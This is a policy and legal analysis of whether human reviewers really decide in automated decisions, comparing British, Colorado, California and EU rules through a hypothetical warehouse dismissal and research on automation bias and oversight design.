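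The point about phantom braking is good but concerns only the third feature. General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 whose system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking. This shows that the first two features were possible at the time, but it doesn't prove that Tesla's design was defective, since one rival's product is not an industry standard. Under Florida's test, it also matters whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, so a manufacturer is not automatically liable for every feature it left out.

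### Shared fault

Dividing the fault between the driver and the manufacturer, as the Miami jury did, gives both a reason to be careful, because neither can shift all the blame to the other. It also fits the facts of these crashes, in which the driver's inattention and the car's poor design each made the other more dangerous.

It is slow, however. The verdict came more than six years after the crash in Key Largo. It also depends on evidence that the manufacturer often holds. Wagner complained in 2019 that cars, unlike aircraft, did not have to carry black boxes and that the authorities often had trouble getting the data. The EU has since made event data recorders compulsory in new cars, but these record only a few seconds around a crash, so they would not reveal 23 earlier lockouts.

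Many cases never reach a jury. In mid-2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash involving its Full Self-Driving system (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). It then settled another over a 2023 crash in which a car using Autopilot hit a parked fire truck (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026). A settlement may compensate a family quickly, but it ends the case without a finding about who was at fault.

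Victims can lose out as well. The judgment required Tesla to pay only its one-third share of the $129 million in compensatory damages. The other $86 million was the driver's share, and few drivers have that much money or insurance.

### Just culture in aviation

Wagner preferred the approach of Regulation 376/2014, the EU's law on reporting safety incidents in civil aviation. It calls for a "just culture", in which organisations do not punish front-line staff for actions and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but still do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The aim is to get people to report mistakes. A pilot who expects punishment for misreading a display may not report it, and other pilots may then make the same mistake.

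This protects workers more than it protects the public's right to an answer, so it needs a separate rule about who compensates the victims. It also leaves national criminal law in force. Vasquez might have gained little from it, because a court could well regard using a phone for much of a test drive as gross negligence. Other Uber operators could have gained more. If they had felt safe reporting that they couldn't stay alert alone, Uber might have restored the second operator before anyone died. The idea hardly works for a private motorist like McGee, who had no employer to report to and no professional training to be judged against.

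### Britain's immunity for users

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further and removes the user's criminal liability for the way the car drives. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it to step in immediately. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat, whom the act calls the "user-in-charge", commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

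The user must still stay fit to drive and take over when the car asks, and the immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. The car has to give enough warning for the user to realistically take over. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates people injured while the car is driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims need not wait for a jury to divide the blame. The 2024 act also creates offences for marketing that could make people think a car drives itself when it does not. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

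Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had this immunity, because both of their cars depended on someone watching the road. British drivers who supervise a Level 2 system also remain fully liable. Under the act, if a car needs a person to monitor it, that person is the driver and the company may not call the car self-driving. This stops companies from advertising automation and then blaming the human, but it does not make Level 2 supervision easier.

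### What carries over to offices

Drivers' takeover times do not apply to people who review decisions in an office. A car travelling at 31 metres a second keeps moving whether or not its driver is ready, while a loan refusal can wait until someone has read the file. If an office reviewer has no time to think, the reason is nearly always that the deployer set the number of cases to clear. The deployer therefore has less excuse than a car maker and a simpler remedy, which is to assign fewer cases.

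Fault can also be shared in loan and hiring decisions, but mostly between organisations. Someone wrongly refused a loan or a job usually claims against the company, not the employee who clicked, and the GDPR places its duties on the deployer. Percentages of fault would be more useful for dividing responsibility between a bank and the agency that supplied its score. Dividing fault between a bank and its own reviewer could even do harm, because it would give the bank a reason to argue that the reviewer should have noticed the mistake.

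Just culture carries over best. Reviewers work in organisations, see many similar cases and are often the first to notice that the software keeps making the same error. They need to be able to report this, and to override a result in good faith, without fearing for their jobs. Debby Day, a doctor who worked at Cigna, describes the opposite. She says managers threatened her job over her speed when she was correcting mistakes in patients' files. The exception for gross negligence would have to take account of working conditions, because a reviewer who cannot open a file is not at fault in the same way as one who has it open and ignores it.

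Immunity is riskier to copy, because a law that only excused reviewers would leave the rejected applicant with nobody to hold responsible. The British scheme avoids this by combining the user's immunity with an authorised company that answers in the user's place. The closest equivalent in an office would be a lender that stops putting an employee's name on its refusal letters, openly declares the refusals automated, takes responsibility for them and gives applicants the safeguards in Article 22.

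## Laws that define a real human decision: Britain, Colorado and California

The wording of Article 22 gave courts in Luxembourg, Amsterdam and Vienna little help in working out whether a person had really decided. Lawmakers in Britain, Colorado and California have since written their own tests. The British test is how far a person was involved, the Colorado test is how much the machine influenced the result, and the test in California's new employment law is how heavily the employer relied on software. California's privacy rules contain a separate test.

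### A dismissal in two minutes

Suppose a warehouse company has 900 employees and annual revenue of $60 million. Its software scores staff on how many items their scanners record, how many errors they make and how often they arrive late. In September 2027 the software gives Dana Ellis 31 out of 100 and recommends dismissing her. Her manager looks at the score, the recommendation and a chart of her recorded items, and approves the dismissal after two minutes.

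The manager never opens Ellis's personnel file. It contains a note that her scanner was faulty for nine days and missed about a third of the items she picked.

Unlike the invented lender's reviewer, this manager could have read the file and could have refused without asking anyone. The decision would therefore comply with a law that required only formal authority.

### Britain: "no meaningful human involvement"

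After leaving the EU, Britain kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so the word "meaningful" is part of British law, not just of advisory guidelines.

The act doesn't define the word, but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. Ellis's score is a profile of her work, and her manager considered almost nothing else, so this factor counts heavily against the company.

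Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations stating that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of cases. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could use this power to set the minimum standard Wagner wanted, for example by stating that a manager who has not seen the employee's file is not meaningfully involved. But a minister could also use it to declare that a signature is enough.

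The act also allows far more automation than the previous law did. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has described the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". On 31 March 2026 the ICO began consulting on new guidance, which matters because the act leaves so much open.

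Ellis's dismissal would probably count as solely automated, but that alone would not make it unlawful. The company would have to tell her about the decision, let her respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asked for it. She could then point out the faulty scanner. If the manager's two minutes counted as meaningful involvement, Article 22C would give her none of these safeguards.

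Human review therefore has two functions in British law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and a company may also have to provide it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI (London's public-sector technology office) and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out both functions and advises that review should be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. If the review before Ellis's dismissal was hasty, Ellis could be entitled to a proper one afterwards.

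Suppose the score also counts days of sick leave, which are health data. Article 22B prohibits a solely automated decision based even partly on such data, with narrow exceptions. The company would need Ellis's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contractual need or legal authority. It would probably have neither. Whether the dismissal is lawful could then depend on the manager's approval, so the company has a much stronger motive to call that approval meaningful.

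The act applies a looser test to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an officer could reject the machine's output but never did, the decisions would still not count as entirely automated, so the act allows these agencies the kind of human involvement that Wagner called rubber-stamping.

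Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in November 2025 that the act had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making", Computer Weekly reported. She spoke during an inquiry that led to a report in September 2026. The committee also questioned the ICO, in a session of *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), the day before the new articles took effect.

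Carlo's criticism is fair on the prohibition, since most companies no longer need an exception before they automate a decision. It is less convincing for people in Ellis's position, because the new article expressly requires the manager's involvement to be meaningful, which the old one did not.

### Colorado: presuming that the score mattered

A company can't avoid Colorado's new law just by adding a person to the decision process. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which became law in May, covers software that "materially influences" important decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing. It replaced a 2024 law that the state never implemented, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

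Software has a material influence on a decision if its output is more than a negligible factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. This definition can include software that supports a real human decision, because a manager who studies all the evidence may still give some weight to a score.

An outsider can rarely tell whether a score affected someone's judgment, so the state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that sometimes presume it did. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. The presumption applies if the software produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". If a recruiter saw a candidate's score before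 rejecting them, the employer must show that the score did not materially influence the rejection.

According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the presumption in the attorney general's August draft would have applied only if the final outcome was consistent with the output. The adopted wording that Staney quotes does not include this condition. Instead, an employer can use a decision that departed from the output as one piece of evidence.

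The employer can also rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the software's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject.

These points closely match Wagner's criteria on time, qualification, information and agency, but here the employer must produce the evidence. It can therefore no longer rely on the rejected candidate not knowing what happened in the office. Neither Wagner's criteria nor the rules that Staney quotes specify a number of minutes.

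In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. It can't do so if the manager simply hires the first person on a ranked list. Staney also quotes a warning from the law firm Fisher Phillips: "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

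A judgment that the manager recorded before seeing the score may be the strongest evidence. Under the August draft, an employer could use such a record as a rebuttal, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Under the adopted wording, an employer that hides the score until the manager has decided may avoid the presumption altogether. That would be sensible, because the manager would have to think about the case first.

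### What Colorado's law would do for Ellis

The act protects employees as well as applicants, and it defines an adverse outcome to include a decision that "terminates" access to an opportunity, so it should cover Ellis's dismissal. Her employer would struggle to rebut the presumption because the manager, who had authority and probably knew the work, considered only the software's output and a chart of the data behind it.

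The company would have to tell Ellis within 30 days what part the software had played. She would have the right to ask it to correct the number of items her scanner had recorded, but not the score itself. She could also ask for a human review, which the company would have to complete within 45 days, according to Staney, and without help from AI.

The act sets a higher standard for this second review than the manager met the first time. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the software's limitations and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and may not "default to the system output". A reviewer who followed these rules would open the file and find the note about the scanner.

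However, the company must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and if the company refuses, Ellis can't sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Enforcement is on hold while a court considers a challenge by the AI company xAI. Staney reports that the hold will last until two weeks after the judge rules.

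### California: a human must "corroborate"

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It bars employers from using automated systems to break labour or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's protected status, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and penalise them for it. Its requirements for human involvement cover only discipline and dismissal. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system for these decisions. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The employer may not use output that this person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or that the employer can't corroborate.

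The act defines none of these three terms. Ellis's employer would say that it did not rely solely on the software because a manager approved the dismissal. A court might reply that the manager contributed nothing. The employer's more promising argument would be that it relied primarily on the software and that the manager corroborated the result.

The act makes that argument easier by allowing the person to use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS stands for automated decision system). The manager looked at a chart of Ellis's recorded items. The chart agreed with her low score because the software had calculated the score from the same records, which the faulty scanner had distorted. The act mentions personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews as other possible sources, but it doesn't require the employer to use any of them.

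The bill seemed stricter when Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it. His office said in a press release, *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, that the bill would require "independent verification". Checking a score against its own input data is not independent in any useful sense, and the word "independent" does not appear in the section on corroboration that became law.

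SB 947 is stronger on proof. Once an employer is shown to have used such a system to make the decision, it must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal put a similar burden on Uber, but California's legislature has written it into the statute.

When the company tells Ellis about her dismissal, it must also send her a separate notice stating that it relied primarily on software and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. She can then request a description of the data about her. If it shows far fewer items than she remembers picking, she has a good chance of discovering the problem herself. But here too the company makes the first classification, and if it decides its reliance was less than "primary", it will send no notice.

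### California's privacy rules

From 1 January 2027 the company must also follow rules from California's privacy agency. They cover technology that uses personal information to "replace or substantially replace human decision-making", as quoted in Mondaq's *CCPA Finalizes Rules on Implicit Bias Risks Cyber Security Audits*. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a significant decision without "human involvement".

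*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) summarises the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Ellis's manager probably meets the first and third conditions but not the second, because the note about the scanner was relevant and the manager didn't look for it. Under the rules, the decision would therefore count as made without human involvement. The company would have had to notify Ellis before using the software. It would also generally have to let her opt out or appeal to a person who could overturn the decision.

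This is the clearest definition of the four, and the easiest for a manager to follow. It is also narrower than some people expected. During the rulemaking, commenters complained that the proposed definition might include spreadsheets and tools that merely assist people, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The final version excludes software whose output a person properly reviews, even if that output strongly influences the result.

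The table summarises the likely outcome for Ellis under each law, assuming that all of them are in force in September 2027.

| | Britain | Colorado | California, SB 947 | California, privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Was there meaningful human involvement? | Did the output materially influence the decision? | Did the employer rely solely or primarily on software? | Did a person understand and analyse the evidence, with authority to change the result? |
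| The two-minute approval | Probably not meaningful | Probably fails to rebut the presumption | Probably primary reliance, and arguably corroborated | Probably not human involvement |
| What Ellis can get | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention | Explanation, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable | Notice and a description of her data | Notice, access to information, an opt-out or human appeal |

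None of these laws would automatically give Ellis her job back. SB 947 comes closest to prohibiting the dismissal, because it bars the employer from using an output that it can't corroborate. But the dismissal would break that rule only if a court rejected the chart as corroboration.

### Where coverage ends

Ellis would have less protection if she were a self-employed courier. Colorado's act covers only work that creates, or may create, an employer-employee relationship. SB 947 also protects only employees. Its rule on proof mentions "deactivation", the platforms' term for cutting off a worker, but its requirements for human involvement refer only to discipline and termination. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects genuinely self-employed people too. Britain's articles apply to anyone about whom a company makes a significant decision using personal data.

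Colorado's definition of a consequential decision also leaves out activities relating to fraud-prevention technology. A self-employed driver there who lost an account over a fraud flag, as the Uber drivers did, might therefore fall outside the act on two grounds, self-employment and the fraud exclusion. The act exempts most organisations that federal health privacy law covers, except as employers, so it would do little about batch refusals like Cigna's.

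A rejected job applicant could use the Colorado act or California's privacy rules, but not SB 947. The privacy rules exclude many small firms. They apply only to a business that has annual revenue of more than about $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing that information. SB 947 has no such threshold, but a union can waive it in a collective agreement that provides other protection from algorithmic management.

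None of these laws gives the manager much protection. SB 947 prohibits retaliation against employees who use their rights under it, but doesn't expressly protect a manager who keeps rejecting the software's recommendations. In discrimination cases, Colorado's act divides fault between the company that uses the software and its developer. That is a sensible alternative to binary liability, but the act doesn't address how the company may treat its own reviewer.

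### The burden on employers with real reviewers

Business groups objected most strongly to Colorado's presumption. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, said the law's threshold was significantly lower than California's. This is true, but Colorado's law also imposes lighter duties. California requires an opt-out or an appeal, while a Colorado employer can meet its first duty with a prominent public notice and owes an individual explanation only after an adverse decision.

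The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the attorney general to narrow the presumption to match the statute, and complained that the state had published no estimate of the costs (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The complaint about costs is reasonable. The legal objection is weaker, because the act expressly lets the attorney general adopt "presumptions". It still has some merit, since the act requires an output to affect the outcome, and a manager can see a score without being affected by it.

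An honest employer could lose under such a rule. A manager who has worked with Ellis for ten years might read her whole file, talk to her for an hour and keep no notes. The review would be real, but the employer might be unable to prove it. Many employers may be in this position. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, couldn't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had reached a decision.

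The time needed to keep notes depends mainly on the number of decisions. If a manager needs five minutes to record the reasons for each one, a company that dismisses 200 people a year will spend about 17 hours on it, which is little when people's jobs are at stake. A company that scores 20,000 job applicants would need nearly 1,700 hours, close to a year of full-time work.

Colorado's presumption determines only whether the act applies, not whether the employer has done anything wrong. An employer with careful but undocumented reviews can instead accept that the act applies, send the notices and offer reconsideration. The consequences are more serious under SB 947, where an employer that fails to prove its case may have violated the act itself.

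### Why token reviewers remain cheap

Others object that these laws require too little. Consumer groups including EPIC urged Colorado to adopt stronger rules. Under SB 947, a company might find it cheaper to risk penalties than to review decisions properly. Suppose a proper review of a dismissal takes three hours and a manager costs $50 an hour. The review costs $150, while a two-minute approval costs less than $2. Each token review therefore saves about $148, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation, so the company would save money overall if fewer than three in ten token reviews led to a penalty.

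This calculation leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and possible punitive damages. It also assumes that the company doesn't mind dismissing good workers by mistake. But the chance of a penalty may be well below three in ten, because the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has to bring the case, and many workers will never know there was anything to report.

A company could also produce evidence of a review without a real review taking place. It could keep Ellis's file open on the manager's screen for 20 minutes and require the manager to tick a box confirming an independent assessment. Rules about time and access make faking a review take more effort than a single click, and they give investigators something to check, but they can't ensure that the manager reads the note about the scanner.

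## Which design features show that the reviewer does not decide

An employer can fake evidence of a careful review, so a court or regulator needs signs that are harder to fake. Reviewers at Uber, Cigna, the German police and elsewhere worked under very different conditions, and comparing them helps to identify which features indicate that a reviewer lacks real control and which are incidental.

### Eight groups of reviewers

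| Reviewers | Time per case | Information | Authority | Who selects the items | Cost of disagreeing | Who bears the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bank advisers | Not known | Bank data, outside score, the applicant's account | Can depart from the traffic light | Applicants apply, software sorts them | Career risk if the loan fails | Mainly the companies |
| Uber's fraud team | Not known | Uber's records, plus an interview with one driver of four | Either of two reviewers could block a closure | Fraud software | Not known | Uber |
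| German passenger analysts | About 11 minutes (rough estimate) | Booking and police data | Discard 59% of matches | Matching software | None reported | The authorities, possibly also the officer at the gate |
| Polish job counsellors | Not known, but workloads were heavy | Interview and 24 scored answers | Could change a profile | Every registered jobseeker | A logged change and a written reason | Never settled |
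| Austrian job counsellors (pilot) | Not known | Interview and an explained score | Could depart from the score, and sometimes had to | Every jobseeker | Little, since the AMS planned to question those who never disagreed | The AMS |
| Cigna's medical directors | 1.2 seconds | No patient records | Could refuse to sign | Code-matching software | A worse monthly speed score | Cigna in court, though the doctor's name is on the letter |
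| Facebook's moderators in 2019 | A few seconds | Mainly the post | Could leave a post up | Software, using complaints | Other software checked their answers | The platform |
| Drivers supervising a car | Seconds | The road ahead | Full control | Nobody, as the car can fail anywhere | Almost none | The driver, alone or with the manufacturer |

Every group had formal authority to disagree with the software, including the doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, so having that authority is almost no evidence that someone decided. Reviewers can also lose it in practice. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), some managers of Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited changes to profiles because they feared scrutiny from above. Counsellors also lacked training and clear guidance on when to make a change.

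In most of these workplaces, software also chooses what the reviewers see. A Cigna doctor sees only the claims that software has marked for refusal, and an analyst sees only the passengers it has matched, so both can correct a false alarm but can't catch a case the software missed. Reviewers can still decide the outcome of the cases they see, since the German analysts discard more than half of the list they receive.

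In the office cases, claimants and regulators mostly pursued the company. Only the supervising drivers had to answer personally for serious harm, and they had more control than anyone else in the table, so the blame did not fall quite as Wagner feared. More authority would not help the drivers, because their problem is attention and reaction time.

Time, information and the extra work of disagreeing vary the most. The extra work may be the most revealing, because a company usually writes it into its procedures, where an investigator can find it. Polish counsellors had to justify a change but not an approval. German analysts have to document every review, whether they agree or disagree. Suppose the invented lender's reviewer needs ten minutes to justify an override. At 72 seconds per application, that is enough time for about eight approvals. A reviewer with a daily quota would soon learn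 to agree, even with good information on the screen.

### The Spanish authority's list

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority's (AEPD's) guide to applying Article 22, recommends assessing the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence.

According to the AEPD, a reviewer first needs the power to change the outcome. A prison officer who carries out a judge's parole decision, for example, cannot change that decision or the software's prediction of reoffending behind it. The reviewer also needs the training to evaluate the result and freedom from pressure to accept it, as well as the means to act, including relevant information, usable tools and enough time. The AEPD gives the hypothetical case of someone who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which would require reading 21 pages a minute.

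Much of this overlaps with Wagner's seven criteria, but the AEPD pays more attention to pressure on reviewers. It points out that an organisation that has invested in a system may discourage staff from questioning it, limit how many results they can dispute, or penalise them for disputing one. It also considers whether the reviewer can intervene before the decision takes effect. If software stops a passenger from boarding a flight, a reviewer who looks at the case the next morning is too late to prevent this, however much time and authority they have.

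Wagner's criteria include the reviewer's liability and whether they get help with distressing work, both of which the AEPD leaves out. He also asked how far the reviewer has to adapt to the system, which the AEPD touches on only by saying that reviewers need tools that present the data in a usable form. Wagner cared about how employers treat reviewers as well as how the law classifies decisions. A moderator without counselling may still make real decisions, so the AEPD's omission is reasonable for classification, but its list doesn't address the moderator's need for support.

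Wagner's criteria are also mostly matters of degree, while the AEPD presents its own more like conditions, so having plenty of time does not make up for a reviewer's lack of power to change the outcome. Conditions fit the yes-or-no test in Article 22 better, but the AEPD sets no minimum for any of them. Its guide therefore offers little help in judging a reviewer who has to read two pages a minute, while 21 pages a minute is clearly too fast.

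### What the software lets the reviewer do

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) borrows the oracle machine from computability theory, which studies what programs can compute. An oracle machine can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer, and in this paper the outside source is a person.

A question counts as a "real query" only if the person's answer can change which results remain possible. The option of stopping the program doesn't count. This gives three arrangements, which the researchers illustrate with a route planner in a car:

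- In trivial monitoring, the software asks no real queries, so the person can stop it but cannot otherwise change the result. The planner shows the driver one route to accept or reject.
- In an endpoint action, the software asks one real query at the end, and the answer becomes the result. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- In an involved interaction, the software asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The driver and the planner work out the destination, departure time and stops together.

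Let x be the case, h the software's calculation and f the person's judgment. In trivial monitoring, the result is h(x), which does not depend on the person's judgment. In an endpoint action, the result is f(h(x)), because the person judges what the software has prepared. In an involved interaction, the software uses the person's first answer to work out its next question, so the calculation uses f repeatedly. Mathematicians call the endpoint action a many-one reduction and the involved interaction a Turing reduction.

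If the invented lender's reviewer could only confirm or delay a refusal, that would be trivial monitoring. The German risk analyst who takes over a yellow case and chooses the outcome performs an endpoint action. The Polish counsellors are harder to classify. They entered answers to 16 questions and could then change the profile, which looks like an involved interaction, but Chiodo and colleagues note that one long menu at the end could replace any fixed series of questions. They add that such a menu would be impractical for a person, since 20 yes-or-no questions would require more than a million options.

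Counsellors in the Polish system reportedly changed fewer than 1% of profiles, however the system is classified. The formal account describes the choices a design gives reviewers, but not how they use them. Even if the reviewer's decision function f returns whatever the software recommends, the arrangement still counts as an endpoint action. An investigator could use the account to rule out a system that gives the reviewer no real choice, but would need other evidence to show that a reviewer used the choice they had.

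The word "trivial" can also mislead. A passenger analyst accepts or rejects a match, much as the driver accepts or rejects the single route. If rejecting the match merely stops the process, the German analysts are trivial monitors, even though they spare many passengers an unjustified check. They are answering a real query if "no further action" counts as a result. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a system can be a crucial safety role, and it may be the only part of the review that matters to someone facing a refusal or a search.

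Each real query reveals something about how the software is reaching its result, but the more often work passes between people and software, the harder it is to say who is responsible. The researchers want lawmakers to take this into account and avoid scapegoating reviewers. They distinguish a failure of the person, such as fatigue, from a failure of the process, such as too little time to react. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews would be mainly a failure of the process.

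### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) classify human involvement by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process can't produce a decision without that person, they are "in the loop" and act as a gate. If the system produces decisions by default and the person can only prevent, change or override them, they are "on the loop" and act as a switch.

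Suppose the invented lender's reviewer is ill for a day. If every application needs the reviewer's approval, 400 applications wait until someone returns. If the lender has set its software to send each refusal after an hour unless the reviewer objects, all of that day's refusals go out without anyone reviewing them. On a normal day the two arrangements look almost identical, because the same person sits at the same screen.

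Baum and Laux treat a compulsory sign-off as a gate, even when it is routine. Cigna's medical directors were therefore in the loop in the strictest sense if no refusal could go out without their signature. The driver of a Tesla on Autopilot was a switch, because the car kept steering whether or not the driver was watching. Yet that driver could have prevented a death by looking up, while a doctor without the patient's file had little chance of spotting a bad refusal. So a process can require a person's approval for every decision even if that person never changes the outcome.

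Baum and Laux acknowledge this. They describe their categories as causal positions and say that people also need the capacity, information and authority to use them. The distinction is still useful because it prevents the common mistake of assuming that a person made a decision because their signature was required.

It also helps clarify when a person can intervene. Someone acting as a switch may step in before a decision takes effect, review past decisions to improve later ones, or set limits in advance. Only the first can change the outcome for a particular applicant. Experts who sample moderation complaints are reviewing past decisions.

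A loan reviewer might have to approve every application and also watch for signs that the software is going wrong. Baum and Laux regard combining these jobs as a design problem. A reviewer who has approved 8,000 results in a month has an obvious reason not to report that many of them were mistaken.

### Logs, timings and planted errors

A single decision rarely proves anything about how the reviewer works. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier discuss how a court could establish automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They conclude that proving it usually takes many decisions, and that the most practical evidence is an expert's assessment of the reviewers' working conditions. The expert could check time stamps for signs that reviewers were not paying attention.

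Good logs would record when the reviewer started each case, which documents they opened, what the software recommended and what the reviewer decided. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on every case, regardless of its contents, is probably not weighing the evidence. But logs can't show whether the reviewer read a document that was on the screen.

An override rate alone does not show whether a reviewer is really deciding. The EDPS reports that an external audit found Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. An officer who overrides exactly those 50 agrees with it 95% of the time, but so does one who overrides 50 at random and catches only two or three of the errors. A high override rate is not proof either, since a reviewer can disagree often and be wrong, or the software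 can be so poor that its mistakes are obvious.

Telling the two officers apart requires knowing which results were wrong, and the most direct way to know is to plant errors. Airport security already uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends it mainly to keep people alert, but the results are also evidence of what they notice.

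The invented lender could do the same with fictional applicants. It could hide 50 of them among the 8,000 applications its reviewer handles in a month, each with a recommendation that the payslips plainly contradict. At 72 seconds each, they would take the reviewer one hour. If the reviewer caught five, the true detection rate would probably lie between 3% and 22%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the review does not work. The invented reviewer can't open the payslips and so would probably catch none, which would be the lender's fault.

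Planted errors cover only the mistakes that the auditor thought of, and reviewers may recognise a clumsy fake. They also test whether reviewers notice errors, but not whether they would dare to act on them when a manager is waiting. An external auditor should therefore choose the cases, and the reviewer should have to go through the normal override procedure.

An investigator could also compare reviewers' answers before and after they see the software's, as suggested earlier for the Austrian counsellors. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had participants judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, shown either before or after they made their own judgment. Incorrect support affected their judgments, particularly when they saw it first. This comparison takes more work than planting errors, because reviewers have to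 work through every case in the sample from the beginning.

### An experiment in which human review made results worse

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested what happens when people can adjust a machine's advice. In an online experiment, 292 participants used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. Some participants had to accept the estimate, while others could change it.

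The researchers chose human estimates that almost matched the model's and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average. Their summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, adds that the participants were students at ETH Zurich, a leading technical university, and that both sources were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles.

When participants could not change the model's estimate, they chose the model 66% of the time. When they could, the figure rose by seven percentage points and they felt more confident in their predictions, but their changes made the predictions less accurate. The ability to change estimates was also a weak safeguard, because participants were less likely to correct the estimates with the largest errors and tended to make smaller changes when they did.

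The loss of accuracy should be interpreted cautiously, because the drop was not statistically significant among participants who used the model's advice and could adjust it. The students were also not professionals, and a short profile gave them little information for spotting a bad estimate. In that respect they were more like the invented lender's reviewer, who sees only a name and a score, than a counsellor who has just interviewed a jobseeker. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt reviewers who have no information of their own, but weaker evidence against those who do.

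Professional experience doesn't remove the problem. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply, regardless of experience. The EDPS also cites research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which found that 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

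The higher uptake may be the more troubling result from Zurich. If people trust a system more because they can correct it, adding a reviewer may help spread the system even when the corrections don't help. An employer might adopt a hiring score it would never have used without a reviewer because a manager can change the score, even if the manager seldom does.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

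The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for credit scoring, employment and public services. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

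None of this applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both articles, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety laws.

Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A private lender could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027, make no significant design changes and avoid these duties for years.

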